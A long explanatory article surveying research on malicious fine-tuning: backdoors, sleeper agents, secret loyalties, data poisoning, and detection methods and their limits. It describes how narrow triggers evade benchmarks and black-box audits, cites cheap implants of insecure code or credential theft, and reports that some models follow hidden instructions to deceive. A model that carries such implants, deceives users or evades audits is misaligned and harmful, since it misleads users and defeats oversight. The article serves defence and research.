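# Malicious Fine-Tuning of Language Models: Implanted Bias and Deception, and Why They Are Hard to Detect

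## What fine-tuning changes, and how models are normally checked

Malicious fine-tuning means training an existing language model further so that it produces misleading, biased or harmful output under conditions its users do not know about. Suppose an online pharmacy downloads a free model that a stranger has fine-tuned for customer service. The model scores well on standard tests and correctly answers questions about deliveries, refunds and most medicines, but it gives confident, well-written false answers whenever a customer asks about vaccines.

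Researchers have built models much like this one. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained four commercial models to answer falsely on one trivia subject and correctly on others. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave false answers to about 65% of questions on the chosen subject and about 3% of the rest, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly before this training. The training also made the models' answers unusually terse, which a customer might have found suspicious. Newer generations have since superseded all four models.

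### How fine-tuning works

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and software that calculates with them. Given some text, the software calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a paragraph-long answer takes a hundred or more separate predictions. The weights contain no list of facts that a buyer could read and correct. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because many weights together give "Paris" a high probability at that point.

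Developers set the weights by training on an enormous body of text and then on examples of helpful, safe behaviour. Fine-tuning carries on from there with a small, chosen set of examples, and the base model is the model as it stood before. Each example pairs an input x, say a customer's question, with a response y that the trainer wants. For every token of that response, the training software calculates how probable the model currently makes it, works out which way to shift the weights to make it more probable, and shifts them by a small amount. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as:

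maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The formula adds up the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each wanted token, across all the responses in the examples, and fine-tuning looks for the weights that make this total as large as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so the procedure that teaches a model a shop's refund policy will teach it false answers about vaccines just as readily.

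The formula also doesn't determine how the tuned model responds to questions unlike any of the examples. The change sometimes generalises in unexpected ways. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models trained on false trivia also produced more hateful text, although none of the examples contained any.

### LoRA: a small addition to a large matrix

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. Hu and colleagues devised a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Where the base model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a model with a LoRA adapter calculates:

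h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B, which are both much smaller than W, and leaves W fixed. If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 16, A maps the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B maps those 16 back to 4,096. The rank is the number of values passed from A to B.

According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the number of values the adapter trains is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. With a rank of 16 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072. The full matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, so the adapter trains 0.78% as many. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues tried, the adapter took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

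B starts at zero, so the model is identical to its base when training begins. After training, the trainer can add BA to W and save the sum. Hu and colleagues valued this because the merged model runs as fast as the original. It also means that a buyer may receive a file with the same layout as the base model's and no separate adapter. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the merged ones, but the result is a table of unlabeled numbers.

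Small adapters can give a model quite elaborate behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to make 56 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known fault so they can practise finding it. The 14 faults include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties.

### What fluency, perplexity and KL divergence measure

Fluency is the grammatical, coherent and relevant quality of a text. It has no natural unit, so evaluators ask people, or another model, to rate a sample of responses and take the mean. For n responses with ratings s₁ to sₙ:

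fluency = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The pharmacy model's falsehoods about vaccines could earn full marks.

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens that actually occur in a text. Lower values mean better prediction. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Fine-tuning raises these same log-probabilities on the training text, so training a model on a set of lies lowers its perplexity on those lies.

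KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's. At a single position in a text:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

P(v) is the base model's probability for the token v, and Q(v) is the tuned model's. To compute the divergence at one position in a text, evaluators take the logarithm of P(v)/Q(v) for every possible token, weight it by P(v), and add up the results. They then average over many positions in many texts. Two identical models score zero. If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

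A fine-tuned model can have a serious fault even if its average divergence from its base model is low. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions. On ordinary user conversations, these models diverged from their base models by less than 0.006 nats. Lamerton and Roger correctly take this as confirmation that the models still behave normally on harmless inputs. But this measurement can't rule out harmful behaviour under the narrow conditions, because ordinary conversations rarely meet them. A model that diverged by a drastic 2 nats on one token in a thousand, and nowhere else, would average only 0.002 nats.

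None of these calculations checks a model's output against facts about the world. Perplexity compares a text with a prediction, and KL divergence compares two sets of predictions, so if the base model is already slanted, its slant becomes part of the baseline. Measuring truth requires questions with known answers, while measuring fairness requires matched questions about different groups or parties and an agreed standard of equal treatment, which is harder to find. Some people who build these systems confuse the measures with the goals. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier interview study in which practitioners talked about perplexity when asked about their goals for quality.

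### The usual checks before a model goes into service

A company that adopts another party's model cannot see what went into it. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a problem of hiring an agent with hidden characteristics, and names two signals that a data scientist can use, the model card (a written description of the model) and scores on benchmarks for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. If the model comes from an attacker, the card may be misleading because the attacker writes it.

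A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is often the percentage answered correctly. Skill benchmarks such as MMLU resemble school and university exams. Safety tests measure how many harmful requests a model refuses, or check its output for toxic language. A single score combines results from many topics, so false answers on one topic can have little effect on it. If two questions on a 1,000-question test are about vaccines, a model that answers both falsely loses only 0.2 percentage points.

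In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and change). The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Its accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would have had no warning. The small difference is hardly surprising, since toxicity tests aren't designed to check facts about the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin also edited the weights directly rather than fine-tuning the model, and their employer was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

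Many product teams do not run full benchmarks. In the first half of 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they typed in some prompts and judged the responses by feel. Several consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of models, but none reported running a complete suite such as MMLU on a product in use, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with subject experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers.

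*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found much the same habit. Of its 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people, 82% had tested models by using them informally. When asked what they judged by, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own work. One participant in the research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had tried an automatic metric a few times and said "it seemed OK so I didn't look too closely."

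These samples are small, and the researchers recruited largely through professional networks and social media. Most of van der Maden's interviewees used big providers' models rather than downloads from strangers. Their habits are sensible enough for the faults they expect. Someone who tries a model on tasks from their own work will notice clumsy prose or a wrong figure in a familiar report, but not a false answer on a subject they never raise. A customer who doesn't know the right answer also has no reason to press the thumbs-down button.

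Official guidance is still new. The US standards agency, NIST, sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

### Black-box and white-box access

The checks a person can run on a model depend on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also includes the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers computed while the model processes a text) and the ability to fine-tune the model further. Partial access, such as to the probabilities behind each token, counts as grey-box. Perplexity and KL divergence are calculated from those probabilities, so a person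 who sees only a chat window cannot calculate either.

Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code and internal test results.

Sheshadri and colleagues compare black-box and white-box tools. One of the black-box tools supplies the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Another tool, which is white-box, breaks activations down into features a person can interpret.

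The pharmacy holds the weights and could commission a white-box audit, but it only chats with the model and scores it on a benchmark. These are black-box methods even when the tester has the weights. A customer of a hosted service cannot commission a white-box audit. Neither the pharmacy nor the customer has the training examples, which would be the most direct evidence.

### Backdoors, activation conditions and secret loyalties

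An implanted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately trained or edited into a model without telling its users. A broad political slant will show in almost any political conversation, but a backdoor stays dormant until a particular condition is met. Microsoft research released in February 2026 describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to carry out a malicious activity if a certain phrase appears. When the condition is a fixed word or phrase, researchers call it a trigger. The condition can also be a subject, a type of user or a kind of task. In the pharmacy's case, it is any question about vaccines.

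Selectivity measures how reliably the behaviour stays absent when its condition is absent. Lamerton and Roger calculate it from near-miss conversations, which resemble the right circumstances but should not trigger the behaviour. Selectivity is one minus the share of these conversations in which the behaviour appears, so a selectivity of 98% means that it appears in two out of every hundred.

A secret loyalty is a tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, group or state without saying so. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, name a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible beneficiaries. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their scheme, in which loyalties vary along two dimensions. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single trigger to the model's continuous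 assessment of its situation. The second is how much freedom the model has to choose its actions, from one prescribed action to whatever seems useful in context. A simple backdoor is at the narrow end of both. Loyalties at the broad end require much more of the model, because nobody has specified in advance what it should do.

### Who could make a covert change

A covert change can enter at several points between the first training run and the conversation with a user.

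| Who | Where the change enters | What the user can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader of a tuned model | A public model library | The weights, but rarely the training examples |
| Supplier of training data | Text or examples that a developer trains on | A model whose developer may suspect nothing |
| Insider at a developer | Training data, training runs or saved weights | Whatever the developer chooses to release |
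| Intruder | The same systems, through a break-in | Whatever the developer chooses to release |
| Firm that deploys a model for others | Between the developer's release and the chat window | Usually only the answers |

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded their altered model to Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Their account name was one letter short of "EleutherAI", the name of the group that made the original. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two revealed the experiment. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Huynh calling it "mostly an educational example with little impact", since the model was weak and otherwise unchanged.

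Data suppliers and insiders differ in how much they control. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that anyone can plant text on the public web and hope a developer collects it, but they cannot be sure it will pass the developer's filters or have the intended effect. The data for later stages of training is mostly private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider, who may also know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority but work more directly with the data and weights.

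An intruder might bypass the training pipeline by preparing an altered model elsewhere and swapping it for the genuine file. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because they have the money, skills and motives. A state can also recruit an insider. They also list terrorist groups and, in the future, AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. They think ordinary criminals are unlikely to try, since ransomware and theft pay better. These judgements are based on capability and incentive, with few known cases to support them.

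The firm that deploys a model deserves more attention as a possible attacker. A website chatbot or voice assistant may run on a well-known model, but Vaugrante and colleagues observe that users usually cannot trace what happened to the model between its release and the product they use. The firm would not need to break in or use a false name to tamper with the model, because it already controls the system its customers use.

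### Accidental bias, hidden prompts and malware

A model can give the same answers whether its training data was skewed by accident or on purpose. A developer who trains on news articles that favour one side of an issue may get a slanted model without wanting it, and Microsoft notes that benign failures can also produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. Answers alone cannot establish intent, so an investigator who wants to prove malice needs training records, messages or witnesses.

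A deploying firm can also leave the weights unchanged and add a hidden instruction to the text the model receives before each question. Without that instruction, the same weights behave normally.

Malware in a model file is a different kind of attack, aimed at the computer. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code, which can run an attacker's commands as soon as somebody loads the model, from tampering with weights, which changes only what the model produces. Conventional security scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but they cannot detect that a model has been trained to make false claims about vaccines, because that change is spread across millions of ordinary-looking numbers.

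Malicious code in model files is a current problem. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The operators of the main campaign hid a remote-control program for Windows computers at the end of the model files. They later altered the chat template, the part of the file that formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. Both the program and the template are outside the weights, so the count of five can't be used to estimate how many of those repositories hold a model with an implanted behaviour.

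## Four views of how serious the danger is

People who study covert changes to language models build on one another's experiments but disagree about how much users should worry and what to do. Some argue that covert changes are cheap to make and that ordinary testing cannot detect them. Others expect defenders who can read a model's internals to find whatever an attacker has put there. Advocates of provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and what has happened to it since, argue that no examination of a finished model can justify trusting it. A fourth view is that the practical danger is smaller than the laboratory results suggest. Several researchers hold more than one of these positions.

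### Cheap to make and hard to notice

Vaugrante and colleagues argue that users would soon suspect a model that gave false answers about everything, but may not suspect one that is wrong about only one subject. They add that such a model takes few resources to make, and that their method is simpler and takes fewer resources than earlier ways of planting false information. They conclude that, because users usually cannot trace such changes, the risk of a real attack grows with the number of websites, apps and voice assistants that run on language models. They want developers to secure their models against this kind of training.

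They believe an attacker could do the same with vaccination, immigration or climate change, which is plausible but goes beyond their trivia experiments. They also did not measure whether people believed the false answers. If readers usually recognized the answers as false, the attack would still work technically but matter much less.

The argument that testing fails comes mainly from Lamerton and Roger. To expose a model's hidden loyalty through conversation alone, an auditor has to find both the beneficiary and the condition that activates the loyalty. An auditor who knows neither must try them in combination, and a hundred possible beneficiaries and a hundred possible conditions make 10,000 pairs. Each pair needs a batch of conversations, because the model does not misbehave every time, and a comparison with an untampered model, because untampered models sometimes give loyal-looking answers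 to extreme prompts. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors can't feasibly test every pair and would have to guess which beneficiaries are most likely.

They still consider defence possible, and call monitoring of the training data "a primary line of defence". They did not try white-box methods on their models, but they encourage other researchers to do so. A questioning technique that exposed a model's loyalty without any hint about whom it benefits would undercut their main claim.

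Lamerton and Roger took up the subject because of an argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People trying to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove that obstacle, and if they were secretly loyal to one leader, nobody else would know until it was too late. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore treats secret loyalties as a key risk factor for coups. It calls for researchers to build model organisms with such loyalties and measure how well existing defences work on them.

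In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Miyazono warns that a state could sabotage a rival's AI by poisoning its training data. The damage would spread as the model was used. Microsoft and Google already rely on AI for a substantial part of their code, Miyazono points out, so a model that planted security holes under certain conditions could affect a great deal of software.

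The most explicit account of what the gravest version requires comes from Banerjee, in a post for a blog on computing policy. Banerjee calls sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for its beneficiary across many situations, the most severe long-term threat. Such a model could pursue power for its beneficiary much as a rogue AI might pursue it for itself, and could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to train. The argument depends on two assumptions:

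1. Training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition.
2. Proving that a model has the disposition is difficult.

If the first is false, the attacker cannot count on the model. If the second is false, defenders can find the loyalty and withdraw the model. Banerjee finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain, and would like to see a survey of alignment researchers on the question.

The two assumptions may both hold, even though a defender could use the same test that an attacker uses to confirm that a loyalty took hold. The attacker knows whom the model is supposed to favour, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better once they had that information. So an attacker could well be able to verify a loyalty that defenders cannot find.

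Banerjee thought the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on anyone's behalf, but expected them to gain both soon. Banerjee advises protecting the training data first, and notes that companies have a detailed framework for preventing theft of their model weights but nothing equivalent for preventing tampering with the models.

### What a defender can read inside the model

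A backdoored model has to detect its trigger before it can act on it. This detection happens in the model's activations, where a defender with white-box access can look for it. The defender might then find the backdoor without waiting for the model to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* gave an early version of this argument in 2024. "Sleeper agent" is another name for a model with a backdoor. The researchers reasoned that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception, whatever it writes. They used a probe, a simple calculation on the activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave. The probe worked very well on their own sleeper agents, but they warned that the clear signal might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoors.

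The researchers were mainly concerned with models that become deceptive without anybody intending it, and the warning is serious for those models. It matters less for finding deliberate implants, since an attacker also has to insert the backdoor somehow, although an attacker might use a method that leaves a fainter trace. The researchers say it is still an open question whether probes are useful more widely, and they propose to answer it by testing models that have become deceptive on their own.

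Microsoft's team for detecting backdoors asked two questions. Do backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones? And can a scanner recover the trigger without accusing too many clean models? In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the team answers yes to both for the models it tested, and describes three signs:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
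- It has memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and can be led to repeat them.
- It often responds to incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger, so a searcher does not need to guess the exact phrase.

The scanner requires access to a model's weights and works best when a trigger always produces the same response. The online pharmacy's model would be hard to detect this way because its false answers vary with the question. Microsoft says the scanner is not a "silver bullet" and recommends using it alongside secure development, testing and monitoring.

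Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, argue more generally that a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if ordinary inputs leave it dormant, so a collection of ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain its trigger. The defender trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on such a collection. This model learns how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts, but it cannot learn the hidden behaviour because that behaviour never appears in training. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for differences in their activations.

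The differences also appear on subjects close to the activation condition. For example, a defender who tries a few questions about medicines might see a modest difference and follow it towards vaccines. This is an advantage over questioning the model, where the answers don't show whether a question was close to the condition or far from it.

The attacker then faces a trade-off, because users easily notice a behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations, while one that appears only rarely stands out from the model's everyday workings. Haselhorst and colleagues tried training a model to hide this difference, and its backdoor became unreliable. But they tested only one backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

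They acknowledge other limits. An arbitrary password used as a trigger has no related subjects through which it could be detected. The suspect models they tested were all fairly small, and backdoors made in a laboratory may be easier to detect than those made by a determined attacker. Two honestly trained models can also differ in how they refuse requests, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. The researchers recommend the method as one layer of evidence for a human auditor and state that a clean result doesn't prove that nothing was implanted. An implanted behaviour that worked reliably and left no measurable difference would refute their central claim.

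### Why some would rather have records

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, accepts much of the case for inspecting a model's weights but warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). In Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), he demonstrated that a very small edit to the weights can give an AI agent a backdoor that standard safety tests miss. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), released the same day, the most advanced AI agents can identify such edits when they examine the weights.

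He argues that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights. An investigator who has the original can see exactly which weights changed, instead of having to judge which ones look odd. Microsoft's security staff say that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implants of this kind tend to make large changes in a few places. So a buyer needs the original and good reason to believe it is authentic, and only provenance can supply that reason.

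Microsoft recommends comparing every new version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update, Pogorelec reports. It also advises companies to test for hidden triggers, restrict what an AI agent can do, run the code it writes in isolation and require human approval for consequential actions. The restrictions on agents limit the harm a backdoor can do even if every check on the model fails.

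Comparing a model with the original will not help if the original already had the fault, perhaps from an insider or from poisoned data the developer collected. Huynh and Hardouin therefore want proof that the weights came from a particular training set and training program. They doubt that a model library could screen uploads with benchmarks, because it would have to reject tampered models without rejecting healthy ones, and someone would have to keep inventing tests for new kinds of tampering.

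Huynh and Hardouin argue that publishing the training data and code does not solve the problem either. Randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. A buyer therefore can't check that the published data and code produced the model. They conclude that cryptographic proof is needed to establish this.

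Their employer, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because its forthcoming tool, AICert, was meant to supply such proof. Their point about reproducing weights doesn't depend on that interest. But even a perfect record of a model's training data doesn't show that the data was harmless, so somebody still has to examine the data.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, raises the same problem for people who use a model through a company's service. Even if a developer publishes a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and invites auditors to check it, users cannot confirm that the system the auditors examined is the one they are using. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now normally let independent parties rebuild the software and compare a hash of each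 component (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). A matching hash would show users that the audited and deployed models are identical, but they would still rely on the audit for everything else.

Only a method with a mathematical guarantee could refute Papailiopoulos's claim about proof beyond any doubt. His practical advice is easier to challenge. Companies would have less need for provenance if scans caught nearly every implant without access to the original weights, even when the attackers had studied the scans. A backdoor in a model with complete and genuine records would also challenge his advice, because it would show that records are not enough.

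### The case for worrying less

It is hard to find a researcher who defends this whole position. Its parts are mostly concessions by people who take the danger seriously.

A dishonest company that controls a chatbot can give it a hidden instruction to deceive, which Vaugrante and colleagues call "an even simpler approach" than fine-tuning. Several of the models they tested this way complied, though others refused or soon reverted to honest answers. The company can change or delete such an instruction in seconds, so it may have little reason to fine-tune. But a hidden instruction works only for someone who controls the service. Fine-tuning remains the more useful method for an attacker who uploads a model to a public library, because that person has no control over the instructions other people will give it.

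The behaviors implanted in laboratory models are also fragile. Lamerton and Roger concede that their models' loyalty appeared less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversations, even though the auditor knew what to look for. Vaugrante and colleagues admit that their models' terse style could weaken the deception in real use. These are reasons to doubt that present methods would give an attacker a dependable tool. But Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behavior more reliable. The fragility also matters for the case for inspection, because a detector that has been tried only on crudely trained models may do worse against a skilled attacker's.

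Banerjee gives the most direct reasons for fearing some attacks and not others. Banerjee is "not that concerned" about a broad political slant, because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. Testing before release will probably reveal a backdoor that responds to common conditions, and one that responds only to an obscure phrase can do harm only where that phrase occurs.

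Banerjee recognises that this reasoning does not rule out a targeted attack, because spies who have already broken into an organisation's software could plant the obscure phrase there themselves. Banerjee is unsure how much to worry about simple backdoors today and would worry much more if AI with general human-level ability were close.

Few attacks have been recorded. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an introduction to Anthropic's experiments, says its writers are "not aware of any" real sleeper agents and that none may exist yet. Banerjee knows of no successful attack that gave a model a meaningful political bias by poisoning its pretraining text.

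Anyone reassured by the short list of reported cases is assuming that defenders can find implanted behaviours. If defenders could do so reliably and had examined many models, the lack of cases would be good evidence that attacks are rare. If testing usually misses implants, few cases would be reported whether attacks were rare or common. Banerjee makes a similar point about sabotage between states, where the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about.

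None of these people recommends ignoring the problem. A company persuaded by their concessions might sensibly spend first on ordinary security and on limiting what its AI agents can do, and only later on searching models for hidden loyalties. A documented attack on a widely used model, or a model organism whose hidden behaviour stayed reliable in realistic use, would be a strong reason to change that order.

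### Where the views meet and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model works poorly, and they recommend looking inside it. Haselhorst and colleagues do this and warn that a clean result is not conclusive. Papailiopoulos gives the same warning about scans but expects capable AI agents to catch many edits.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether it is enough to reduce the risk or necessary to rule it out. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models in a library have a backdoor and a scan catches nine of the 10. Ignoring false alarms, a company that uses only models that pass cuts its risk from 1% to about 0.1%. That might satisfy the pharmacy, but it would not satisfy a defence ministry, because the backdoor the scan missed may be the work of the most skilled attacker, who is also the most likely to target the ministry.

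Provenance can also make inspection more effective. Banerjee suggests that a developer with tamper-proof training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the data contained the trigger phrase, this could reveal both the phrase and the backdoor it activates. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

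The disagreements that remain come down to eight questions.

1. How little money, data and access does a covert change take? Vaugrante and colleagues stress how few resources their attack needed, whereas Banerjee and Aarne expect states to be the likeliest attackers.
2. What can an attacker implant? Banerjee's worst case requires a loyalty that adapts to new situations. Lamerton and Roger have built only a narrow one.
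3. Can a change stay confined to one subject while the model remains fluent on the rest? Any spillover into style or other topics gives users a chance to notice.
4. Do ordinary tests and questioning miss it? Banerjee expects testing to catch backdoors with common triggers, and Lamerton and Roger show how it can fail when the conditions are narrow. Many realistic attacks would lie somewhere between.
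5. Does reading a model's internals reveal it, even in large models and against attackers who know the detection methods?
6. Can data checks or further training prevent or remove it? Lamerton and Roger put data monitoring first but warn that attackers may learn to make poisoned data look innocent. Anthropic found that backdoors could survive standard safety training.
7. Can proof of origin stand in for testing? Huynh and Hardouin want a record that reaches back to the training data, while a comparison of the kind Papailiopoulos describes begins with the original weights and has to take them on trust.
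8. What does implanted bias do to the people who use a model, and has anyone used it against them? Vaugrante and colleagues fear that tampered models could spread extremism and conspiracy theories. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor which makes a model mildly prefer one politician would change much.

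## How little money, data and access a covert change takes

Vaugrante and colleagues, who stress how cheap a covert change is, consider a different attack from Banerjee and Aarne, who worry mainly about states. Making a free model answer badly on one subject takes computing, some examples and the skill to run the training. Computing has become cheap, and the examples and skill have become easy to obtain, at least for simple behaviours. An attacker who wants a tampered model inside a rival government must also get that government to use it. Who the attacker is matters far more for reaching users than for making the change.

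### Computing

Until a few years ago, fine-tuning a large model required a rack of expensive hardware. The training software has to keep the model's weights in memory, along with the direction of the next change and a running record of earlier changes for each weight it adjusts. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) puts the total at more than 780 gigabytes for a model with 65 billion weights, which would nearly fill ten 80-gigabyte graphics cards.

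LoRA avoids most of this because it trains only a small adapter. The frozen base weights must still fit in memory, and for the 65-billion-parameter model they take up 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Quantised LoRA, or QLoRA, cuts that to about 33 gigabytes by storing each frozen weight in four bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, using a separate scale for each small block of weights to limit rounding errors. During training, the software expands a block to higher precision whenever a calculation needs it, and adjusts only the adapter, which it stores more precisely. This let Dettmers and colleagues tune the model on a single 48-gigabyte card.

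Some developers now release models already in four-bit form. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters and fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, written for the security company AISLE, Mada used LoRA to alter it and four other open-weight models from Alibaba, Cohere and IBM. Each model needed one graphics card and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. Mada puts the computing bill at about $30 and leaves it unclear whether that covers one model or all five, so the total was at most about $150.

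### What recent demonstrations cost

The best-known cost figure comes from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. In July 2026 she described on X how she had implanted a security flaw in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes her steps. She began with a harmless test, training a model to write code in a different style. The model learned the style quickly and kept using it even when told directly to return to the old one.

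Paxton-Fear then trained the real flaw into the model with ten examples. The model began regularly writing code that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine, including for requests in subject areas the training had not covered. She found larger models easier to change than small ones.

The experiment shows that a harmful coding habit is cheap to implant, but it is weaker evidence that a well-hidden one is. Antipov reports no figure for how often the flaw appeared, and no test of whether the model wrote safe code under any conditions. A model that writes flawed code on all sorts of tasks has no true backdoor, and any customer might catch the flaw with an ordinary code scanner. In Antipov's account nobody tried to detect anything, although Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, writes of systems being compromised "without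 detection". Paxton-Fear also did not have to persuade a stranger to install the model.

Other demonstrations have cost about as little. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on a model that stole login details when it saw a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. *Show HN*, a 2025 forum post, describes "BadSeek", a model its developer trained to slip malicious code into web pages.

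| Who made the change | What the model did | Reported cost and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear, in Antipov | Wrote code with a security flaw | Under $100, about an hour, 10 examples |
| Mada | Added a harmless marker line to one project's code | About $30 of computing, up to a few hours per model, 2,500 examples in most runs |
| ProjectDiscovery, in slabb | Stole login details after a trigger phrase | Under $50 |
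| BadSeek's developer, in *Show HN* | Added malicious code to web pages | 30 minutes on one graphics card, under 100 examples |

These sums leave out labour. Mada built the training data by hand, and a specialist's time for that work could easily cost more than the computing. Several people who report low prices also work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. The prices are still plausible, because legitimate customisation of the same models uses the same software and hardware.

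### Ten examples, 250 documents or a tenth of a percent

The number of examples needed depends on what the attacker wants. Paxton-Fear used ten examples to teach a broad habit of writing insecure code. A capable model has already seen a lot of insecure code, so the examples probably taught it nothing new about security holes and only made it more likely to write one. Mada wanted the model to add its marker line only when it fixed code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model therefore had to learn when to leave the line out as well as how to add it, and most runs used 2,500 examples, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. That is 250 times what Paxton-Fear used, but still a small amount of data by the field's standards.

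An attacker without access to the model has to plant text where developers will collect it. According to Anthropic, this can include personal websites and blog posts. The poisoned pages are then mixed with billions of others that the attacker doesn't control. Researchers had generally assumed that poisoned text had to make up a certain share of the training data, so the attack would get harder as datasets grew because the attacker would have to plant more text.

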